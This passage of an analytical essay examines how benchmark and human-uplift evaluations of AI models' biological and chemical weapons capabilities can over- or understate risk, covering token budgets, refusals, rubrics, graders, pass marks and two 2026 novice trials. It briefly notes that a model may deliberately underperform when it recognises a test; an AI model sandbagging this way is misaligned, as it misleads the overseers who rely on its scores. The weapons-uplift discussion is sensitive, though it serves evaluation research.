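One reason is that errors accumulate over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 12% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 95% triples that to 36%. A model can therefore score well on single questions and still fail at the whole project, and a small improvement in its score can make a large practical difference. This is one way usefulness could jump without warning, as SecureBio fears.

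Evaluators can check benchmark scores for errors by comparing them with the results of uplift trials. Turner's 2026 review is mainly about the gap between scores and real-world risk. Until someone has measured that gap, a high score is a reason to run a more realistic test.

### Budgets that are too small

AI models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. If testers stop them too early, the score understates what a patient user could get from them.

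Critics raised this about Anthropic's RNA task, which the company runs with the gene-therapy firm Dyno Therapeutics. Each participant receives RNA sequences with measurements from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the measurements for other sequences, and then designs new ones to score as high as possible. Humans had two to three hours, while models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

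The outside reviewers of Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 thought the models were given too few resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the models' resources. Those prices alone would put the figure between 6 and 15 times.

Neither ratio shows that the token limit lowered the scores, because a model may finish or stop making progress before reaching it. But there was room for improvement, since only one of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's when Anthropic tested it in June.

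Anthropic also ran a more generous version, with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. The strongest models improved on most measures, but they also received eight graded reports from earlier attempts, so the improvement could have come from the time, the tokens or the reports.

The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the token budget, show how scores change with it, or justify the current limit. The second option would be the most useful. Testers could run the task with one, two, four and eight million tokens and change nothing else. If the score levels off, the budget is large enough. If it is still rising at eight million, the result is a lower bound.

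More resources do not always help, though. In another Dyno task, models predicted whether modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Several models, though not Mythos 5, did worse after Anthropic gave them public data on a related virus, apparently because the data misled them. Testers should therefore try several set-ups and look at the best result, instead of assuming that the one with the most resources is best.

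### Refusals scored as failures

If testers score refusals as zero, a cautious model looks incapable, and someone who gets around its refusals will find it far more useful than its score implied.

Counting refusals as zeros can lower a score by a very large amount. On one of Liu and colleagues' DNA design tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in more than half of its attempts and got a perfect score on the rest. Counting the refusals as zeros would have put its score below 50%. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested 16 combinations of models and software on legitimate research tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. At a 74% refusal rate, the highest possible score would be 26%.

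Liu and colleagues leave refusals out of the score and report them separately. This keeps refusals from counting as zeros, but it can cause a new error because the remaining attempts may be easier or less sensitive than the ones the model refused. On their most sensitive task, three models refused every time, so they have no score. An evaluator should treat a missing score as missing evidence, since it doesn't rule out the ability.

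The better solution is to test a helpful-only model, but even that can give too low a score. On one long virology task in 2025, Anthropic's finished models scored higher than the helpful-only versions it had tested. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the automated CB-1 tests on an earlier helpful-only version and expected the final model to have similar abilities, but did not compare the two directly. A developer with time to test both should use the higher score.

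### Broken tools

In agent tasks, a model has to run programs and save files, so a fault in the testing software can look like a lack of skill. While updating its tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed a few errors in how models called their tools. These errors had lowered some of Claude Opus 4.8's published scores. Anthropic corrected the scores, but the changes were very small and didn't alter any verdict. Still, nobody had noticed the errors during a full round of testing and publication, and a worse one could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

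*BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents that analyse microscope images. Its designers ran the known correct answers through the grading system and confirmed that they scored close to 1.0. They also sort every run into one of four groups: the agent delivered a result, delivered nothing, crashed, or was refused by the provider's safety filter. Evaluators can then easily tell whether a low average comes mostly from crashes or from bad science.

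Even working test software can lower a model's score if it doesn't show the model its errors. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory-robot task, performance was better on a real robot than in simulation, possibly because a person passed each error message back to the model until the program ran.

A model may also underperform deliberately if it recognises a test, and nobody has a conclusive way to rule this out.

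### Marking schemes that reward length

Graders of long answers usually work from a rubric, a list of points that earn marks. A model that writes more tends to cover more of the list, whether or not it understands the subject better.

On a long virology task, Anthropic measured 0.77 for Mythos 5, against 0.81 for its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the lower score to style rather than a real loss of ability, because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric. The shorter answers put a generally stronger model below the pass mark of 0.80, which made it look less hazardous.

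Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the missing steps could matter because CB-1 is about people with basic training, who are most likely to need every small step. However, they could ask the model to fill in the gaps. Testers can find out whether the model is able to do so by asking for those steps in the prompt and grading the new answers. If the score rises above 0.81, the model was able to give the steps but had left them out.

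Test scores can also overestimate a model's capability, because a model that writes long answers can earn marks for points it does not understand. Graders can guard against this by comparing answers of similar length and deducting marks for errors that would make the whole plan fail.

### Tests that models have outgrown

People call a test "saturated" either when models beat the expert average or when they approach a perfect score. In May 2025, Anthropic called the VCT saturated because even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the expert average. A month later, Ho and Berg wrote that two of the three most common public benchmarks were largely saturated but that the third, the VCT, was not, because models were still far from a perfect score.

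If every new model passes the expert mark, passing it cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and an evaluator who relied on the mark alone would raise an alarm about all of them. But the scores can still rank models. Anthropic's corrected figures were 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for Opus 4.7 and 0.56 for Mythos 5.

When models approach a perfect score, evaluators risk underestimating them. A model that scores 97% may be slightly better than one that scores 96%, or vastly better at things the test does not cover.

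Analysing individual questions can show how much of a test is still informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, used item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. Many benchmark tasks no longer provided useful information, but a group of hard tasks still did. Recent models had made most of their gains on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk, so a two-point rise in the overall average could hide a much larger rise on those tasks.

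Anthropic made a similar adjustment to the RNA task, which originally measured the accuracy of all predictions and the quality of the single best design. Anthropic found that recent models differed more clearly in their predictions for the top 5% of sequences and in the quality of their typical design, so it now reports those as well.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide progress. On SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45, each with a margin of error of about 0.1. Anthropic took this as weak evidence against a large increase, but warned that gradual changes can hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. Five increases of that size would add 0.20 to the score, though no single one would look important. Evaluators can solve this problem by comparing every new model with the same older model.

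### One attempt or thirty

Scores on the creative biology questions also depend heavily on which attempts evaluators count. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers from 30 attempts at each question scored 0.81. Anthropic thinks the average is fairer because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

Averaging a model's scores across attempts makes sense when answers are hard to check. But when they are easy to check, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes, a user can keep trying until one works, so the average understates what they could achieve. Anthropic has used both methods. For Opus 4's first long virology task, it reported the best of five attempts, 0.83, which was just above the pass mark. Publishing both the average and the best result would let readers choose the one that fits the threat.

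### Too few graders

When people grade a test, the score depends partly on who the graders are. Anthropic asked outside experts to grade models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 questions, while two older models had each beaten them on 18. The lower score is unlikely to mean that Opus 4 knew less, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because of the human grading. The pass mark was 27, so an error of a few questions did not matter for these models, but it would for a model that scored 26.

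Very small panels also decide some of the most important questions. In 2025, Anthropic's expert test of whether Opus 4 could help create new biological threats relied on one specialist over two days. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tried a new exercise in which two pandemic experts probed the model for dangerous ideas. Turner reports that they found the model weak at open-ended thinking about new threats. They may well be right, but a third expert could have drawn out a dangerous idea by trying a different approach.

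Having few participants causes the same problem as having few graders. Anthropic describes its rice-protection exercise as the strongest sign of CB-2 abilities from any single evaluation of Mythos 5. Three of the six teams included a plant-disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. This would happen less often if the specialists were still somewhat better, but six teams are too few to rule that out.

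Graders who know where an answer came from may be biased in either direction. Someone impressed by AI may overlook an error, and a sceptic may look harder for one. People are also poor judges of their own work. In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5, the same experts who guided the model through attack scenarios rated most of those scenarios as feasible.

To reduce these errors, at least two people should grade each answer without knowing who or what wrote it, and testers should publish how often the graders agreed. Mixing in human-written answers gives graders a fair comparison.

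AI graders are cheaper and more consistent than human graders, but they can make the same mistake every time. Persaud, Lee and colleagues built an AI grader at RAND and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025). Among other problems, their rubrics did not reliably capture whether steps were in the right order. *BIABench* lets its AI judge answer "unknown" and reports how often the judge gives that answer, so readers can see how much of a score rests on evidence the judge could assess.

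Who runs the test matters too. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result leads to costly safeguards. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's real ability kept growing. Independent testers with their own unpublished questions are the best check on both problems.

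### The Claude Opus 4 trial and its pass marks

A trial can measure something well and still mislead people if its pass mark is in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 is a clear example.

It was one of the two-day planning trials that compared people using an unsafeguarded Claude model with people who had only the internet. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

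| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of five times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, even a model that produced perfect plans would have shown only a fourfold uplift. Ho and Berg noticed this problem and added that the fivefold figure could make sense if scores above 100% were possible, but Anthropic had not published the range.

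Anthropic gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because it would require a score of 105%. If it means a score of 80%, the model-assisted group could have reached it, which would have been an uplift of 3.2 times.

Multiples also depend heavily on the control group's score. Opus 4's gain of 38 percentage points would have been an uplift of 4.8 times if the controls had scored 10%, but less than two times if they had scored 40%. An easier task or a more skilled control group can make the same gain look much less worrying.

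A result could reach the lower mark of 2.8, but the trial was too small to show reliably whether Opus 4's true uplift was above it. Opus 4's result was 2.53, but the same plans would have put it above the mark if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. If each group had nine people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 times.

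Anthropic judged that 2.53 was too close to the threshold to rule out the hazard, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Given the uncertainty, that was a better way to interpret the trial than applying the threshold strictly. Ho and Berg also thought the precaution was largely justified, although they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons.

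Before the trial, testers can check whether an uplift threshold is reachable by calculating the score it would require at several plausible control scores. Afterwards, they should report the gain both in percentage points and as a multiple, with a range for each. If they change the rubric, they should regrade old answers. Deloitte did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose uplift was 1.53 times under the updated rubric.

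Pass marks can also be badly placed or missing. On LAB-Bench, Anthropic's mark required a model to match humans on all four tasks. Opus 4 missed it because it was poor at reading figures, although an attacker might not need that skill. In a new OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work. According to Turner, OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result, so evaluators cannot use the test to clear the model or raise an alarm.

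### Why the errors do not cancel

Errors that raise scores may not balance those that lower them, because most of the errors described here are systematic. Random errors tend to average out over many measurements, but a leaked answer raises the score every time someone runs the test, and a small budget lowers it every time.

Nobody knows how large most of these errors are, either. A leak might add two points to a score, or 20. The RNA task may have an error in each direction, because the time limit may have held back the humans and the token limit the models. These two errors would cancel only if they were equally large, and nobody has measured either.

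The errors also affect different tests, so they can cancel in the average and still lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a model's true score is 60 on both a knowledge test and an agent task, and the pass mark for each is 70. A leak adds 15 points to the knowledge score and a small budget takes 15 from the agent score, so the evaluator sees 75 and 45. The average is still 60, but an evaluator who restricts any model that passes either test will raise a false alarm. If both true scores were 80, the evaluator would see 95 and 65, and one who restricts only models that pass both tests would miss a hazard.

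Knowing the direction of an error helps evaluators interpret a score even when they don't know the error's size. A low score is most convincing when the likely errors would have raised it, and a high score when they would have lowered it. For example, models did badly on four pathogen tasks despite the leak, which makes those low scores more convincing. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on a second long virology task, and if its short answers lost marks there too, its real ability is higher than that score suggests.

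Before clearing a model because of a low score, evaluators should look for small budgets, refusals, broken tools and strict rubrics. Before restricting one because of a high score, they should look for leaks, guessable questions and weak baselines. If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, evaluators with limited time should spend most of it checking low scores.

| Source of error | Usual effect | Example | Check |
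|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Too high | Models looked up or remembered answers to pathogen-analysis tasks | Use unpublished material; compare private and public questions |
| Multiple-choice format | Too high | Opus 4 matched humans on three LAB-Bench tasks but made critical errors with expert questioners | Hide the question; ask for written answers |
| Weak human baseline | Model looks too strong | ABC-Bench experts had five hours and unfamiliar tools | Give experts their usual tools, more time and better incentives |
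| Knowledge taken for practical ability | Risk looks too high | Opus 4 beat experts on the VCT, but every plan written with it had critical failures | Compare scores with what people achieve using the model |
| Small computing budget | Too low | RNA task limited to a million tokens | Raise the budget until the score levels off |
| Refusals scored as zero | Too low | Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on a DNA task but refused over half the attempts | Test helpful-only and final versions; report refusals separately |
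| Broken tools | Too low | Opus 4.8's scores needed correcting | Run known correct answers through the system; count crashes |
| Rubric that rewards length | Too low for brief answers | Mythos 5 at 0.77, its predecessor at 0.81 | Ask for every step and regrade |
| Saturated test | Either | Every recent Claude model passes the VCT's expert mark | Analyse individual questions; compare with a fixed older model |
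| Choice of attempt | Either | Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best of 30 attempts gave 0.81 | Report both |
| Few or unblinded graders | Either | Opus 4 at 17 out of 33, older models at 18 | Use several blind graders and publish their agreement |
| Badly placed pass mark | Either | A fivefold uplift required a score of 125% | Calculate the required score before the trial |

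## Testing with people: two trials from 2026

Evaluators can only guess from a benchmark score what a person could do with the model. In February 2026, two research teams reported trials that measured this in novices, using much the same mid-2025 models. In the laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the work, but in the trial done at a computer, it more than tripled the share of problems that people got right.

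### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

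The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid and, later, the amount of RNA in a sample. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

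Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Other results slightly favour the AI group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. This difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but narrowly missed significance among all 153. It was also one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

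Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group also reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead at the start of a task tends to stay ahead.

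### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed. Hong and colleagues chose a sample size that would give 90% power if their expectations were right.

| Core task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
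|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They were nearly right about how many people would learn to grow cells without AI, but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

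Odds compare successes with failures, so five successes among 76 people give odds of 5 to 71. Doubling those odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. If AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. Given the five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as took part.

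The trial's 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which rules out the gain of about 22 points that the planners had expected. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a gain of ten percentage points but not a doubling of the completion rate, which was so low that doubling it would add fewer than ten points.

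Mid-2025 models probably provided less than the ten-point gain Righetti assumed when estimating the harm from a miss, if undergraduates over eight weeks are a fair substitute for graduates over three months.

The trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out a whole project, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. A real project would be harder with or without AI, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help with the parts it left out.

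### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest one.

The researchers used two designs. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. This within-subjects design reduces the effect of differences in ability because each person works under both conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single coding task either with or without AI, which is a between-subjects design.

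AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times the original rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the VCT, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts scored 0.222.

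The models often did better on their own than with a novice using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492, experts scored 0.325, and novices with AI scored 0.253. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

The comparison with experts favors the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the same tests.

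The comparison between novices with and without AI has weaknesses too. All the written and multiple-choice results come from the same ten people, with only one or two answering each question. They alternated between conditions in a fixed order, and everyone knew when they had AI. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have given up sooner on questions without AI. Their VCT score without AI was not far above chance, which makes the improvement look larger when expressed as a multiple.

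Some participants had experience evaluating or prompting AI models, so they may have got more out of the models than typical novices would. But even they got less than the models could provide.

AI failed to help on only one set, a long virology problem with several stages. The AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave everyone the published paper the problem was based on, which may have removed the AI group's advantage in finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is a poor guide to how AI affects long projects.

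### Why the results differ

Comparing an odds ratio of 4.16 with a success ratio of 1.42 exaggerates the difference between the trials' results. The table puts both on the same scale, assuming that Zhang and colleagues' internet-only novices were right 5% of the time.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of computer-based problems |
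| Time available | 156 hours over eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per problem |
| Success without AI and with it | 6.6% and 5.2% for all three core tasks | About 5% and just over 17% |
| Estimated multiple of the success rate | 1.42 on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | About 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3) |
| AI safeguards | Classifiers off | On, but about 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with them |

The two ranges barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Laboratory participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to describe in text.

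But lack of hands-on skill cannot be the only reason. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and a trained eye. It did not help people finish the DNA task, much of which involves choosing the right pieces and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no better at requesting the correct ones.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. On the DNA task, for instance, a model could recommend both the wrong pieces and the wrong way of joining them. The planners had expected AI to help most with this task, so bad advice here may account for much of the disappointing result.

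Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest kinds need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, but fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks.

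Weak prompting probably lowered participants' success in both trials. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect, and it was based on how much people used the models, not how well they used them.

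Novices also struggled to recognise bad answers. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with AI who were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer in a laboratory can waste days and leave no time for another attempt, whereas on a test it loses one mark. Finishing the core tasks also required success at all three, so one piece of bad advice could cancel out help received elsewhere.

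### Relying on only one trial

An evaluator who saw only the laboratory trial would probably underestimate the danger and risk a miss. A trial with low power often shows no significant difference even when the uplift is real, so it is easy to mistake that result for evidence of no uplift.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model triples the odds of success and a 90% chance that it has no effect. A non-significant result is 27% likely if the model triples the odds and about 95% likely if it has no effect, so such a result lowers the probability of a tripling from 10% to about 3%. If the evaluator is worried about a doubling instead, the probability falls only to about 7%. With a cut-off of 2%, the evaluator could not clear the model in either case. The actual result is somewhat more reassuring than this calculation implies, because the AI group did slightly worse than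 the internet group instead of narrowly missing significance.

The laboratory trial is also weak evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with basic university-level training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. About half of Hong and colleagues' participants studied biological subjects, but most were still undergraduates and had done very little laboratory work.

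An evaluator who saw only the computer trial would probably make the opposite error and raise a false alarm about novices making a weapon. Nobody in that trial had to make anything, so the fact that novices beat experts doesn't show that they can do an expert's work. The trial is a better guide to whether AI helps people with the digital parts of a project. Even there it could lead to a miss, because the models alone often did better than the people using them, and a more skilled user might match the models.

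One could reasonably conclude from the two trials that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal with finding and analysing information and probably much less with finishing laboratory work. That would justify raising the estimate for the digital parts of a threat more than for the physical parts.

### How quickly the results age

Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, drew lessons from it in an article published by the evaluation group METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by December 2026 the models participants started with were about a year and a half old.

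A finding of no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of uplift. Novices who gain a lot from one model will probably gain at least as much from a more capable successor, unless its safeguards stop them, but the successor could also help novices who gained nothing from the first model. The laboratory trial is therefore becoming less reassuring, while the computer trial is still a useful warning.

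How soon the laboratory result goes out of date also depends on why AI failed to help. Better models might not change the result much for years if the main barrier was manual skill, but it could already be obsolete if the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a 2026 model gave correct advice about the DNA task where a mid-2025 model had been wrong.

Models have also improved at routine laboratory analysis. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. Neither source shows that novices now succeed more often, because people can carry out correct advice badly.

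Forecasters expect slow progress. Before the trial's results came out, the median member of Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning that only 5.2% had, the panel predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. I give these forecasts little weight because the panel made them before the reanalysis showed how much of the AI's advice had been wrong.

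No large laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. Active Site plans to repeat its study and has suggested extending the method to PhD students and to chemical synthesis. Earlier hands-on studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, were small or short. Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

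Reflection ran a small planning exercise without laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Fewer plans from the Beam group earned any marks, and the group's highest score was lower. This comparison helps evaluators judge whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but without an internet-only group it cannot measure uplift, so both models could be very helpful or nearly useless.

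Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to test models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. Skilled staff are harder to find, and this trial occupied four people for more than a year.

Running trials every six months makes sense only if a developer can still correct its decision when the results arrive, and it can't after publishing the model's weights. Righetti also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Otherwise, after a worrying result, they would have to choose between delaying a release and relying on classifiers they had barely tested.

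### Using trials to calibrate cheaper tests

SecureBio suggests using each trial to work out which cheap tests predict uplift. It calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after "correlates of protection" in vaccine research. Those are measurements, such as antibody levels, that help estimate how well a vaccine works.

The method starts with detailed records of how participants used AI. Researchers identify where the model's advice helped someone succeed or led them to fail, then find or write benchmark questions that test the same ability. If a newer model answers correctly where the old one misled people, that suggests it would help them more. Researchers can also compare several models to see whether those with higher scores give people more uplift. They can then test each new model before release on the questions that predict uplift, for perhaps a tenth of the cost of another trial or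 less.

The DNA task shows how much an evaluator could learn from such a calculation. With AI, 12 of 77 people succeeded, or 16%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bad advice stopped 30 of the others and that a newer model would have given 24 of those 30 correct advice. The success rate would have stayed at 16% if none of the 24 had gone on to finish, risen to 26% if a third had, and reached 47% if all had. The benchmark can show that the advice has improved, but it would take another trial to find out how many more people would finish the task as a result.

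Researchers do not yet have enough trials to do this well. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial switched freely between models, so it gives one result for a mixture of models rather than one for each. A future trial could assign each group a different model, but it would need more participants for every added group to keep its statistical power from falling further.

A relationship between scores and uplift could also stop holding because developers suppress the scores or because people find new ways of using AI. A model that could use a camera to watch someone work and correct their technique might help far more than its answers to written questions would suggest. Evaluators would therefore need to keep checking the relationship with new trials, especially after people change how they use the models.

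Turner and two colleagues at the University of Virginia have a grant to study part of this problem, which is how closely benchmark scores track what people can do in a real laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

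## Chemical weapons assessments

Developers often use a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons capabilities, such as Anthropic's CB-1 or OpenAI's High level. But the harm from overestimating or underestimating a model's capabilities differs between the two, and evaluators have much less evidence about how much AI models help with chemical weapons.

### Smaller attacks, more attempts

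Chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the worst chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than the worst epidemic. This makes missing a dangerous chemical capability less harmful than missing a biological one, so the cut-off for judging a model dangerous should be higher.

The number of past attempts, however, is a reason to lower the cut-off. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of events in which ideologically motivated groups or individuals sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 84% of the attacks involved a chemical agent and 10% a biological one. When more people try, a model that helps them does more harm, so underestimating its capabilities is worse.

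Judging by past attacks, the smaller death toll matters more. Attacks of all four kinds killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. If an AI model without safeguards multiplied that toll by ten, it would add about 140 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 that Righetti estimated for a complete miss in biology. At Righetti's valuation, the harm would be about $1.2 billion a year instead of $100 billion. If a false alarm wasted $1 billion a year in either field, the cut-off would be about 1% in biology and 46% in chemistry. If the model multiplied the toll by a hundred, the chemical cut-off would fall to about 7%.

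This comparison makes chemical weapons look safer than they are. The chemical figure comes only from past attacks, while Righetti's includes disasters that have never happened. The chemical figure also leaves out injuries, which outnumber the deaths by more than ten to one. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy, warns that industry stores toxic chemicals in volumes large enough that they could cause substantial harm.

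The number of attempts affects the base rate for classifiers that screen requests. When ten biology requests in a million were malicious, the filter in the earlier example stopped about 1,000 innocent requests for each malicious one it caught. If 80 in a million were malicious, it would stop about 125 innocent requests for each one caught.

But chemistry also has many ordinary uses, from homework and cleaning products to farming and drug manufacture. If people sent eight times as many chemistry requests as biology requests, those 80 malicious requests would be spread over eight million. The filter would again stop about 1,000 innocent requests for each malicious one, and it would block eight times as many people in total. Nobody has published figures that show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

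AI may also add less to a simple chemical attack. About half of the roughly 400 chemical incidents that the National Academies count between 1990 and 2020 ended in the use of an agent, and most perpetrators managed to make a weapon of some sort. Binder finds that such attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Very few of the perpetrators caused mass casualties, however. A useful chemical test would therefore need to distinguish a model that only helps people do what untrained attackers already manage, which would change little, from one that helps them cause harm on a much larger scale, which could change a great deal.

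### Reliance on a multiple-choice test

Few published tests come close to that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, and that it is unclear whether evaluations in either field overestimate or underestimate the risk. The difficulty is partly legal, because a study of how AI helps people develop weapons could break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitute tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals.

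Anthropic's test reports have the same imbalance. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent about one page on chemical evaluations and nine on biological ones. Two months later, all of its automated weapons tests for Claude Mythos 5 were biological.

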